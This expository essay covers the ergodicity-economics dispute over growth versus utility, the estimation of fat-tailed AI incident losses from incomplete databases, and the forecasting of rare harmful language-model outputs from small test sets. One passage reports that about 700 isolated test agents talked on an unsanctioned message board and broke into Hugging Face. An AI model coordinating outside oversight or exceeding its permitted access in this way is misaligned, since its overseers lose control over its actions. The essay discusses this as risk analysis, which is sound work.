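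Eleven researchers, including Peters and researchers from each of the three experiments described below, responded in *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"* (2023). They took Ford and Kay to be saying that the theory works only where no measurable uncertainty is left, which would make its results trivial. They replied that uncertainty is large in the cases they model, and that laboratory experiments can tell the two theories apart. In *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* (2024), Ford and Kay said the eleven had misread them and had not answered their criticism.

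Part of the dispute is about what counts as agreement between the two theories. As long as the dynamics of wealth stay fixed, a growth maximiser makes the same choices as someone with the matching utility function. When the dynamics change, the growth maximiser switches to another function and can rank the same two gambles differently. Peters and Adamou accept that this is irrational under expected utility theory, but think the theory is wrong on this point.

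*Decision Theory and Stochastic Growth*, by Robson, Larry Samuelson and Steiner, comes from outside this dispute and helps explain when each rule fits. It shows that maximising utility is equivalent to maximising growth when risks are idiosyncratic, meaning that they strike each individual separately. Choosing the growth-optimal portfolio is equivalent to maximising growth when the risk is aggregate, meaning that it strikes everyone at once. A threat to the whole planet is an aggregate risk, so this result gives a better reason to look at growth rates than any argument about parallel universes. It still assumes that growth is what should be maximised.

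### Three experiments

Peters and Adamou predict that people will act with a risk aversion of 0 when gambles add or subtract fixed amounts, and of 1 when gambles multiply their wealth. This prediction is specific enough to test and possibly refute.

Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested this in Copenhagen on 18 people in a brain scanner. On each of two days, participants received 1,000 Danish kroner (about $155) and watched abstract images change their balance. On one day each image added or subtracted a fixed sum, and on the other it multiplied the balance by a fixed factor. Participants then made 312 choices between pairs of gambles, each with an even chance of landing on either of two images, without seeing the results. At the end of the day, the experimenters picked ten of the chosen gambles at random and applied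 them to the balance.

The most likely values of risk aversion were 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day. The average shift was 1.001, against a prediction of 1, and every participant shifted in the predicted direction. The raw choices fit the theory less closely. In the 25 trials where linear and logarithmic utility favoured different gambles, participants chose the one favoured by logarithmic utility 72% of the time on the multiplicative day. On the additive day, the theory predicted that they would choose the one favoured by linear utility, but they split almost evenly.

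Doctor and colleagues object that the analysis applied utility to the result of each round as if the participant had made only that choice and received the money. They argue that expected utility theory should apply to the balance at the end of the day, which was all that participants received. They also suggest another cause for the extra caution on the multiplicative day. Multiplying is harder than adding, so participants were less sure of the odds, and people tend to avoid gambles with unclear odds. Meder and colleagues answer that nobody in a scanner could track all the possible paths of their wealth, so it is reasonable to assume that participants considered one round at a time.

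*The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in Brussels that showed 81 people the numbers directly, so nobody had to learn what images meant. Each respondent made 80 choices, mostly between two bets with the same expected value, one riskier than the other. Some respondents could see a clock counting up. In the additive setting, the clock made no difference. In the multiplicative setting, where the safer bet always gave faster growth, respondents with a clock chose it more often, and a difference that large would arise by chance alone less than once in 10,000 tries.

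This is weaker support than it may seem. The experiment compared hurried with unhurried people, and the unhurried ones were further from the growth-maximising choice. Only the six people with the highest final totals won prizes, which rewarded risk-taking because finishing seventh paid no more than finishing last.

The best of the three studies is *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2026), which Peters co-authored. The researchers preregistered their design and analysis and fixed several flaws in the 2021 study. Participants saw their wealth on the screen throughout, each of their 160 choices per session changed it immediately, and their pay was proportional to the final figure. The researchers recruited 68 people and analysed 58, mainly excluding those who hadn't learned the images. All 58 were more risk-averse in the multiplicative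 session than in the additive one, with group estimates of 1.06 and 0.10. Personality mattered too, since people who were more cautious than others in one session tended to be so in the other (a correlation of 0.44).

Skjold and colleagues report overwhelming statistical support for the growth model, but they compared it with a narrow version of expected utility theory. They took the theory to predict that each person applies one fixed utility function to every round, and they analyzed the rounds one at a time. A person with a single, unchanging utility function for *final* wealth could also look more cautious in the multiplicative session.

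Suppose a player has 1,000 points, values final wealth by its logarithm, and must choose between a certain 30 points and an even chance of gaining 300 or losing 200. If later rounds will multiply the total by five, the certain gain leads to 5,150 points. The gamble leads to 6,500 or 4,000, which on a logarithmic scale is as good as a certain 5,099, so the player should take the certain gain. If later rounds will add 4,000 points instead, the certain gain leads to 5,030 and the gamble is as good as a certain 5,044, so the player should gamble. An analyst who looked only at this round would wrongly conclude that the player's utility function had changed.

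It is unclear how much of the measured shift this explains. To lower apparent risk aversion from 1 to 0.1, a player would have to expect later gains of about nine times their current wealth. The experimenters intervened when wealth went too high or too low, so expected later gains may explain only part of the effect. The predicted risk aversion values of 0 and 1 have done well in both Copenhagen studies, and a final-wealth explanation should also have to predict them.

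### From how people choose to how they should

Even a perfect result would only describe how people choose. Doctor and colleagues mention that people reliably underestimate exponential growth, but that doesn't mean they should. Economists have also known for decades that people systematically violate expected utility theory, and many responded by building better descriptions of behaviour while keeping the theory as a standard for good decisions.

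Peters and Adamou defend their standard on evolutionary grounds, arguing that growth maximisers gather more resources in the long run and come to dominate. That could explain why people have growth-maximising instincts, but it doesn't show that someone who would rather give up some growth for security is wrong. Lawson (2022), in *Expected Growth Criterion*, sets out the conditions that preferences must meet to count as maximising growth over time, but someone would still have to argue that our preferences should meet them. Ford makes a similar complaint in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, saying that avoiding the paradoxes of expected value isn't a positive justification for using the growth criterion in ethical decisions.

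If widespread intuitions about choice are some evidence about good choice, as many philosophers think, the experiments help Peters a little. But they involved modest sums and no possibility of ruin. Skjold and colleagues had to drop trials in which a gamble could have taken a player's wealth below zero, because their model can't handle negative wealth. And if intuitions count, we also have to count intuitions about cases where the growth criterion does badly.

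### The growth criterion and extinction

Doctor and colleagues constructed such a case. Someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes, each lasting three rounds. Process A always divides their wealth by 1,000 each round, so they finish with a thousandth of a cent. Process B has a 1-in-10,000 chance each round of multiplying their wealth by 10^−200,000, which is effectively zero, and otherwise multiplies it by 10. B gives them a 99.97% chance of finishing with $10 million.

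Growth rates favour A, which shrinks wealth by 3 powers of ten a round, while B shrinks it by an average of about 19 (0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 200,000 ≈ −19). Virtually everyone would still choose B.

A defender of growth rates can correctly say that three rounds are not the long run. If the game went on for long enough, disaster would strike repeatedly under B and A would end up ahead. But B is more likely than not to be ahead after any number of rounds up to 6,931. So the example shows that a rule for the long run can be a bad rule for a decision over a limited period, though it doesn't refute any theorem about the long run.

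If the disaster in process B reduces wealth to exactly zero, as extinction would, B's growth rate is minus infinity at any constant hazard rate, however small. A therefore ranks above B, as would any process that shrinks a civilisation towards nothing without ever reaching zero.

The problem is worse when both options carry some risk of extinction, as every realistic option does. Suppose the annual chance of extinction is one in two under one policy and one in a billion under another. The first civilisation would last about two years on average and the second about a billion, yet both have a growth rate of minus infinity, so they score the same. Peters and Adamou's criterion cannot rank them even without logarithms. It favours an option if, after a long enough wait, that option is almost certain to have produced more. But by then both civilisations are almost certainly extinct and neither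 has more than the other, so the criterion gives no reason to cut the risk from one in two to one in a billion.

The method also fails to rank policies if the hazard rate falls fast enough to make permanent survival possible. Suppose civilisation has a 98% chance of lasting forever under one policy and a 60% chance under another. Its long-run growth rate might be 2% a year in histories where it survives, and is minus infinity in the others. The time average then depends on which history occurs, so neither policy has the single long-run growth rate that Peters and Adamou's method requires. The method therefore gives every option the same score if extinction is eventually certain, and no score if extinction is possible but not certain.

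Leaving the extinct histories out of the calculation is one way out, but it would be a reckless rule for choosing between risks. In the earlier choice between 4% growth with a 1% hazard rate and 2% growth in safety, the risky option would always win, because only the histories without extinction would count. In one example, Peters and Adamou do keep only the paths that never hit a boundary, but they do this to work out how wealth would be distributed, not to choose between risks.

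The other way out is to pretend that extinction leaves a small remainder. Take a gamble with a 1% chance of extinction and a 99% chance of some gain. If extinction counts as keeping a thousandth of present wealth, the gamble raises average growth when the gain is more than about 7%. If it counts as keeping a billionth, the gain must be more than about 23%. The answer therefore depends on the remainder chosen, and the dynamics of wealth can't determine that choice. It is a judgement about how bad extinction is compared with everything else, which amounts to a utility function. At least here, Ford and Kay are right that a decision theory needs the values of the person deciding.

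The arithmetic behind ergodicity economics still holds. Toda, who calls the programme pseudoscience, derives the same growth-maximising portfolio as Peters. That label is too harsh, because the theory made a numerical prediction that the Copenhagen experiment could have contradicted but didn't. Whether growth should replace utility for ordinary repeated bets is still in dispute. Growth can't replace utility for extinction, because it doesn't distinguish a large risk from a tiny one. In discussing the Copenhagen experiment, Doctor and colleagues suggest that proponents of the two approaches should collaborate. For repeated risks, a natural way to combine the approaches is to use the dynamics to determine how likely each whole history is, then use a utility function to rank the options.

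## Can a record of past AI incidents show how bad the worst one could be?

For catastrophes, the probabilities that matter most are those of the largest losses. Banks and insurers have estimated these from past losses for decades, using long records of exact amounts of money. But records of AI incidents cover only a few years, miss most cases and rarely include a cost.

### How finance models extreme losses

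In 1963 the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot reported that large changes in cotton prices were far more common than a bell curve allows, and that their probabilities followed a power law. In a power law, the probability that a loss X exceeds some amount x is

P(X > x) = (u/x)^α

for every x above a starting point u, where α is the tail exponent. Mandelbrot's exponent for cotton was about 1.7. Below 2 the variance is infinite, so the standard deviation of a sample keeps jumping as new extremes arrive.

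In the 1990s a group of physicists around Eugene Stanley analysed millions of stock returns and found that large moves followed a power law with an exponent close to 3, which gives a finite variance. Under this cubic law, a fall twice as large is an eighth as likely. If a market falls 5% in a day about once a year, it should fall 10% about once in 8 years and 20% about once in 64. A bell curve with a daily standard deviation of 1% would not produce a 10% fall in the age of the universe.

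Some insurance losses have fatter tails than stock returns. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives tail exponents of 1.5 for fire losses and 2.5 for motor liability claims.

Statisticians often measure the exponent with the Hill estimator. They pick a threshold u, take the k losses above it, and average the logarithms of how many times larger than u each one is:

1/α = (1/k) × [ln(X₁/u) + ln(X₂/u) + … + ln(X_k/u)]

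Suppose the threshold is $10 million and four losses exceed it, at $100 million, $40 million, $20 million and $12.5 million. The logarithms of each loss divided by the threshold are 2.30, 1.39, 0.69 and 0.22, which average 1.15. The estimated exponent is the reciprocal of that average, 0.87, so the fitted distribution has an infinite mean. If nobody had reported the $100 million loss, the estimate would be 1.30 and the mean would be finite.

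An estimate of the tail index α from four losses is unreliable, and more data improve it only slowly. Its standard error is about α/√k, where k is the number of losses above the threshold. With 100 such losses and an estimate of 1.1, the 95% range runs from about 0.9 to 1.3, so it's still unclear whether the mean is finite, which requires α to be above 1.

The Hill estimator also takes for granted that the tail is fat. A more flexible method fits a generalized Pareto distribution, which approximates the losses above a high threshold for a very wide range of processes:

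P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β is the scale parameter and ξ is the shape parameter. If ξ is positive, the tail is fat and ξ equals 1/α. If ξ is zero, the tail is thin, and if ξ is negative, there is a largest possible loss. The mean is finite only if ξ is below 1.

Both methods depend on the choice of threshold. According to *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026), raising the threshold can make the formula describe the tail more accurately, but it leaves less data to fit.

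Neither method can show whether the pattern continues beyond the largest loss so far, and sometimes it doesn't. In *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (2025), yearly flood losses in Germany from 1980 to 2013 follow a power law at first but fall away from it among the 15 largest values. Norwegian fire claims behave similarly. Extending a power law can therefore overstate the worst case as well as understate it.

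### Half the loss in 1 event in 2,000

Suppose every AI incident costs at least $10,000, and the costs follow a power law with an exponent α of 1.1. The average cost is α/(α − 1) = 11 times the minimum, or $110,000. Incidents that cost more than m times the minimum account for a share m^(−0.1) of the expected loss. That share is one half when m is 1,024, so half of the expected loss comes from incidents costing more than about $10 million.

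The probability that an incident is that large is 1,024^(−1.1), or 1 in 2,048, so the chance that a record of 500 incidents contains none is (1 − 1/2,048)^500, or 78%. The average cost in records without one is about $55,000, half the true average. The largest incident in a typical record of 500 costs about $4 million, and more than half of the expected loss comes from incidents worse than that.

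An analyst who knew that the costs followed an exact power law could do better by estimating the exponent from all 500 incidents. Even then, the 95% range for the exponent would be about 1.0 to 1.2, which puts the average cost anywhere from about $60,000 to a few million dollars. Real analysts don't know that the power law is exact, so they have to discard the smaller incidents and accept a wider range.

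### The dispute over epidemics

Epidemics are a useful comparison because they can threaten whole societies and historians have recorded them for more than 2,000 years. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The median death toll is 76,000 and the average is 4.9 million.

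Cirillo and Taleb fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the 25 epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people and found ξ = 1.62, a tail exponent of 0.62. A distribution with a tail this heavy has an infinite mean, but no epidemic can kill more people than are alive, so they rescaled the data to make the tail end at the world's population. The fitted curve then implies an average of 7 million deaths per epidemic, compared with 4.9 million in the record, so the record's average understates the risk by about 30%.

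Since old death tolls are unreliable, they also changed every figure at random by up to 20% and repeated this 10,000 times, and ξ stayed above 1. This accounts for errors in the death tolls, but not for the uncertainty from having so few epidemics. The standard error of ξ is 0.52, so the estimate is only 1.2 standard errors above 1, below which the mean is finite.

*Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) reanalysed the same 72 events and found no good evidence that a power law fits them better than a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. A lognormal can be extremely lopsided, but its mean is always finite. When Corral simulated lognormal data, Cirillo and Taleb's two main checks gave results indistinguishable from those for the real epidemics.

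Corral also argued that the record is badly incomplete. Between 735 and 1485 it lists only the Black Death, but since 2000 it lists about one epidemic every two years. Of the 17 epidemics that killed fewer than 10,000 people, only 2 come from the first half of the list. Resampling the data cannot correct for unrecorded epidemics.

The published parameters make it possible to calculate how likely each curve makes an epidemic that kills more than a billion people:

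| Curve fitted to the 72 epidemics | Tail exponent | Chance that an epidemic on the list's scale kills over 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Corral's power law, from 33,100 deaths up | 0.34 | about 1 in 60 |
| Cirillo and Taleb's generalized Pareto, from about 200,000 deaths up | 0.62 | about 1 in 260 |
| Corral's lognormal, from 1,000 deaths up | none | about 1 in 390 |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than six, and the biggest gap is between the two fat-tailed curves, which use different thresholds. Even when capped at the world's population, the lognormal has a mean of about 14 million deaths, roughly three times the average in the record. Both sides' curves therefore imply that the historical average is too low, though by different amounts.

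Corral's later work is more accepting of the power law. *Moments of undersampled distributions* (Corral, 2024) describes epidemic deaths as apparently having a power-law tail with an exponent below 1, and treats the lack of a finite mean as a theoretical difficulty to solve.

### What the AI databases record

The record of AI incidents is shorter than the 2,500-year record of 72 epidemics, but it has many more entries. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) describes how the two best-known databases collect their cases.

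Volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what counts as an incident. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, it held 1,460 incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses language models to sort clusters of news articles. It held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to an incident. The monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so it can list one event several times if newspapers return to it later.

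This makes the counts hard to interpret. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for cases in 2025 in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm among American users, or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. Using OpenAI's published figures on how its models respond, they estimated that about 4 million such conversations took place that year.

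The estimate relies on many assumptions, including that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's. But even if it is 100 times too high, the monitor still captured very few of the cases.

An incident reaches a database only if somebody notices the harm, recognises that AI was involved, keeps a record and tells a journalist or the database. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that sudden, dramatic harms to English speakers are the most likely to be recorded, and slow, widely spread harms the least likely. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), which classified 499 incidents by hand, adds that the databases it used define an incident as a single event. Damage that builds up over years is therefore unlikely to appear.

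Missing cases would matter less if they were missing at random. Suppose the true tail exponent is 1.5, and an incident 100 times as large is 10 times as likely to reach the database. Large incidents are then overrepresented, and the recorded incidents follow a power law with an exponent of 1.0. An analyst would conclude that the mean harm is infinite when it is three times the minimum. If the largest harms are also the slow ones that databases miss, the record instead makes the tail look thinner than it is. Nobody knows which effect is stronger.

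### Why severity ratings don't give a tail exponent

The Hill estimator requires data on how many times larger one loss is than another, which the databases mostly don't provide. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) instead rates the severity of incidents from the AI Incident Database. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analysed its data from June 2026, covering 1,498 incidents, in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*. Each incident has a rating from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and environmental, with separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description.

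These ratings are ordinal, meaning they rank incidents without measuring how far apart they are. In the tracker, a 2018 incident that harmed aeroplane passengers and crew has a 4 for direct physical harm, and one that harmed warehouse workers has a 2. The first is worse, but the scale doesn't show whether it is twice as bad or a thousand times as bad.

The tail exponent depends on how much the loss grows with each step up the rating scale, and that information is missing. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents have a rating of 1, and only 10 have a 5. If each step means a loss ten times as large, these ratings imply an exponent of about 0.5 and an infinite mean. If each step means a loss three times as large, the exponent is about 1.1, and if it means twice as large, about 1.8. The mean is finite in both of those cases. The scale also stops at 5, so two disasters with that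 rating could differ enormously in size.

Giudici and colleagues use methods that need only the order of the ratings, and they don't try to estimate a tail. They warn that a high score on their main measure doesn't show that a kind of harm is more severe overall.

The facts behind any severity figure are also in doubt. When reports didn't say whether harm had occurred, Li and colleagues classified the incident as if the worst had happened. They assumed, for example, that someone whom a chatbot persuaded to have their dog put down had made the wrong decision. This is a reasonable way to classify harms, but it would distort an estimate of their size.

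### Nobody has fitted a tail for AI harm

No published study appears to have fitted a tail exponent to losses from AI. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) reports that there are no systematic records of insurance claims for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). It uses assumed losses and checks their scale against other kinds of incident. According to *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), there are too few data on AI catastrophes to estimate how much extreme losses tend to occur together, and the only option is to rely on similar events, such as cloud outages.

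Where data are lacking, a model has to assume what they would have shown. *Dark Speculation* (2025), which proposes a way to analyse catastrophic risk from advanced AI, explains that even a simple model must start with a distribution of losses per event. Its simplest example is an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, so using it for real estimates would rule out a fat tail from the start. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends describing severe scenarios instead of giving a tail figure when there is no defensible loss distribution.

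Cyber insurance shows what data is needed to fit the tail of a loss distribution. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) used a list of 24 cyber events over 30 years that each cost at least $1 billion. It added smaller events from insurance claims and estimated their cost from the number of victims.

They found that a power law was plausible, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 0.85, which makes events ten times as large five to seven times rarer. They expect an event 100 times as large as the biggest of 2020 to 2024 about once in 206 years, at a cost of $100 billion to $250 billion. That estimate extends the curve far beyond the data, as with the epidemics, but they at least had data that a curve could be fitted to.

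Even without data, the way harm spreads can give a reason to expect a fat tail. Taleb points out that an epidemic's growth rate can have a thin tail while its death toll has a fat one. Suppose a fault in a network of AI agents keeps doubling the damage, with a 50% chance before each doubling that somebody stops it. Damage at least twice as large is then half as likely, which gives a tail exponent of 1. If the chance of stopping it is 75%, the exponent is 2, and if it is 30%, the exponent is about 0.5. So the tail depends on how fast people can contain a problem compared with how fast it grows. This applies only to harms that spread by copying themselves or setting off others, and each kind of harm has some upper limit.

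Larger databases of past incidents may not solve the problem if the worst events come from a different source than most recorded ones. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes this argument about cyberattacks. Most attackers want money, so they avoid destroying the systems they profit from, but a few want to cause as much damage as possible.

Suppose 1 attack in 1,000 is meant to destroy and costs $100 billion, while the rest are for profit and never cost more than $10 million. The worst 0.1% of attacks then cost $100 billion each. We can't estimate that figure from a record made up almost entirely of attacks for profit, and adding more of them wouldn't help. This conclusion assumes two separate types of attacker, and we don't know how common the destructive type is.

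### Fewer incidents per use, larger possible losses

The best available attempt to find a trend is *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), an insurance analysis whose authors include people from insurers, universities and AI companies. The lead author works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did the calculations and has a commercial interest in this market.

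The company built an incident index and a usage index for 2023 to 2025. The incident index averages reports in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's published counts of enforcement actions and reports. The usage index combines numbers of users, messages, units of text processed and business spending. Incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period.

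The company checked whether the result depended on particular data by removing each series and each pair of series in turn. The ratio still fell in 44 of 45 versions, but this check can't rule out a bias that the series share. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting in the AI Incident Database is growing as AI becomes routine, which would make the fall look larger than it was. On the other hand, the company figures include harms that the companies prevented.

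The only comparison within a single company gave a much smaller change. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's enforcement actions and reports grew by a factor of 5.1 and ChatGPT messages by a factor of 5.8, so the ratio of actions and reports to messages fell by only about 12%. The 80% figure is rough, but the overall decline is plausible. Mengesha and colleagues found something similar for chatbots and self-harm, estimating that the rate of bad responses fell from about 60% to 33% in a year.

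Trout and colleagues also see signs that the largest losses are growing. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, which cost the airline a few hundred dollars. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google, claiming that false statements in Google's AI search results had made it lose contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have since filed wrongful-death suits against AI companies. Trout and colleagues cite research showing that AI systems' capabilities have improved faster than their reliability.

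The jump in losses from hundreds of dollars to tens of millions is weaker evidence than the trend in incidents, because it comes from a few well-known cases, some of which the courts haven't decided. The largest loss on record also tends to grow as the record gets longer. If the number of incidents rose 3.8 times, as in the company's index, and the tail exponent stayed at 1.1, we'd expect the largest loss to grow about 3.3 times with no change in the underlying risk. The actual jump is much larger, but the cases weren't chosen in a way that allows a fair comparison.

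Both trends could be real. If incidents per use fall by 80% while the average loss per incident rises more than fivefold, the expected loss per use goes up. Most of that rise would come from incidents too rare to have appeared yet if losses have a fat tail. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the falling ratio does not show how losses are distributed.

The record of nuclear insurers is a reason not to dismiss estimates made from little data. Before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, insurers of American nuclear plants put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor ran, while a government report put it at 1 in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers' figure was about right. However, their engineers inspected the plants rather than fitting a curve to past accidents, and they estimated how often accidents happen, not how bad they could be.

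### Why pooling losses can fail

Insurance works by pooling losses. If the losses are independent and have a finite variance, the average loss across 10,000 customers is about 100 times as predictable as one customer's loss. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists independent losses and a limit on the largest possible loss among the conditions that make a risk insurable.

Fat tails weaken pooling even when losses are independent. With a tail exponent of 1.1, the average loss across 10,000 customers is only about 2.3 times as predictable as one customer's loss. With an exponent of 0.8, pooling makes things worse, because a larger pool is more likely to include a huge loss. The typical average across 10,000 customers is then about ten times the typical loss of one. Insurers avoid this by capping what they pay, which leaves somebody else to bear the rest of the loss. According to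 Trout and colleagues, current limits for AI cover are in the tens of millions of dollars.

Losses that occur together cause a separate problem, even if each loss is small. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because its AI system fails. The expected total is $10 million a year, whether or not the failures are connected. *R-BED* makes the general point that expected losses add up, while dependence affects every other figure.

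If an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of an AI failure that costs the insurer $1 million, it expects to pay $10 million a year on average. If the failures are independent, the total exceeds $20 million in fewer than 1 year in 500. If all the companies use the same AI model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. After three years, there is a 97% chance that the record for the companies sharing a model shows no losses, while the independent companies would have had about 30 failures between them, so the more dangerous portfolio would probably look safer.

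The real market has some of this concentration. Trout and colleagues report that three companies provide more than 80% of the AI models that businesses use. They expect private insurers to offer some cover for disasters costing less than $50 billion and almost none for larger ones. They also note that the danger is lower because many businesses keep a backup provider, each provider offers several models that fail in different ways, and developers fix faults quickly. When they wrote, nobody had exploited a weakness common to all models to cause a major loss.

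Agents can also fail together because they influence one another. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

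If each agent had independently had a 1% chance of joining, about 12 would have joined, and 700 would have been practically impossible. The agents may have drawn one another in through the message board, or they may have been similar enough to respond to the situation in the same way. Either way, a failure rate measured on agents working alone could have been accurate without giving any warning of an attack this large. An insurer covering 700 companies that used such agents could face 700 claims at once from what an incident database might list as a single event.

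## Can tests on thousands of inputs predict failures across billions?

Before a developer releases a model, there are no incidents to study, so the evidence has to come from tests. Suppose two models each fail once in a million uses on average. One, the scattered model, has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each input. The other, the concentrated model, always fails on one input in a million and never fails on the rest.

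A test that tries 1,000 random inputs once each has a 99.9% chance of finding no failures, whichever model it tests. Over a billion uses, each model will fail about 1,000 times. But anyone who finds one of the concentrated model's bad inputs can use it to make the model fail every time, and can share it with others. An attacker would need about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of making the scattered model fail once, and succeeding once would not make the next failure any easier to cause.

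Repeating the same inputs helps reveal failures only in the scattered model. If testers ran each of their 1,000 inputs 1,000 times, they would have a 63% chance of seeing it fail, but still only a 0.1% chance of seeing the concentrated model fail.

### Elicitation probability

The two models differ in their elicitation probabilities, meaning the probability that a given input makes the model produce a specified unwanted behaviour. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. The elicitation probability is one in a million for every input to the scattered model, while for the concentrated model it is 1 for a few inputs and 0 for the rest.

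Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use elicitation probabilities to forecast what will happen over many more queries than anyone has tested. They forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the probability that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour if each runs once:

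1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

where p₁ is the elicitation probability of the first query, and so on. The product has the same form as the formula for surviving year after year, with queries in place of years.

Over a million uses, both models have an aggregate risk of 63%. The scattered model's worst-query risk is one in a million. The concentrated model's worst-query risk is 100% if any of the million queries is a bad one, and there is a 63% chance of that.

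Aggregate risk matters most if a single accidental failure would be a disaster, but worst-query risk matters more if people are trying to cause failures, because they can reuse any query that works. Even a query that works 1% of the time is enough for them, since it has a 95% chance of working at least once in 300 attempts.

The aggregate-risk formula also assumes that one reply has no effect on another. This assumption is reasonable for separate conversations, but not for agents that exchange messages, as the ones that broke into Hugging Face did.

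### Extending the line

Jones and colleagues call their main forecasting technique the Gumbel-tail method. It has five steps.

1. Take a sample of test queries, say 1,000, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the tiny probabilities. A p of one in 10 billion gives a score of −3.14, one in 100,000 gives −2.44, and one half gives 0.37.
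3. Rank the queries by score and use the ranks to estimate how rare each score is. The highest of 1,000 is roughly a one-in-1,000 score, and the tenth highest is roughly a one-in-100 score.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, through the ten highest scores, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
5. Extend the line. The worst of n queries should be about a one-in-n query, so set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Then convert the score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

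A straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent of the worst probability by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10^−10 and the highest is 10^−7, with the other eight on the line between them. The factor is then 0.7, so extending the line gives a worst probability of about 10^−4.9 for 10,000 queries, 10^−3.43 for 100,000 and 10^−2.4 for a million.

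| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability on the line |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 79,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,700 |
| 1 million | 1 in 250 |
| 1 billion | 15% |

Only the first two rows come from the test, and someone who saw only those might reasonably call the model safe.

The justification for a straight line comes from extreme value theory. The same theory underlies the generalized Pareto distribution, which insurers fit to large losses. The line corresponds to that distribution's ξ = 0 case, the Gumbel pattern, in which the tail falls off exponentially. Jones and colleagues give only an informal reason why elicitation scores should follow this pattern rather than one with a fatter tail or a ceiling, so their case for it rests mainly on the accuracy of their forecasts.

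### How good the forecasts were

Researchers used a language model to write 100,000 queries on each of 19 harmful topics in chemistry and biology. In most of the experiments, they measured the probability that a model would give one specific harmful answer, which they could calculate without generating any replies. They then used small sets of queries to forecast the highest probability in much larger sets, and compared the forecasts with the true values.

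Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 86% of the time. Across all settings, including test sets as small as 100 queries, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average error in absolute terms was still below two percentage points.

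The comparison method was a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, so typical queries largely determine its forecast for extreme ones. Its average error on worst-query risk was 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. It underestimated that risk 72% of the time, against 34% for the Gumbel-tail method, and underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. For behaviour frequency, the average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude for the Gumbel-tail method and 3.7 for the log-normal method. In these experiments, typical behaviour was a poor guide to extreme behaviour, and the log-normal method's error on behaviour frequency was larger with 1,000 test queries than with 100.

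The probability of one exact answer is a rough stand-in for harm, because a model can convey the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku generate at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and checked the replies for a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. The researchers also tested multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. On these questions, the Gumbel-tail method's average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method.

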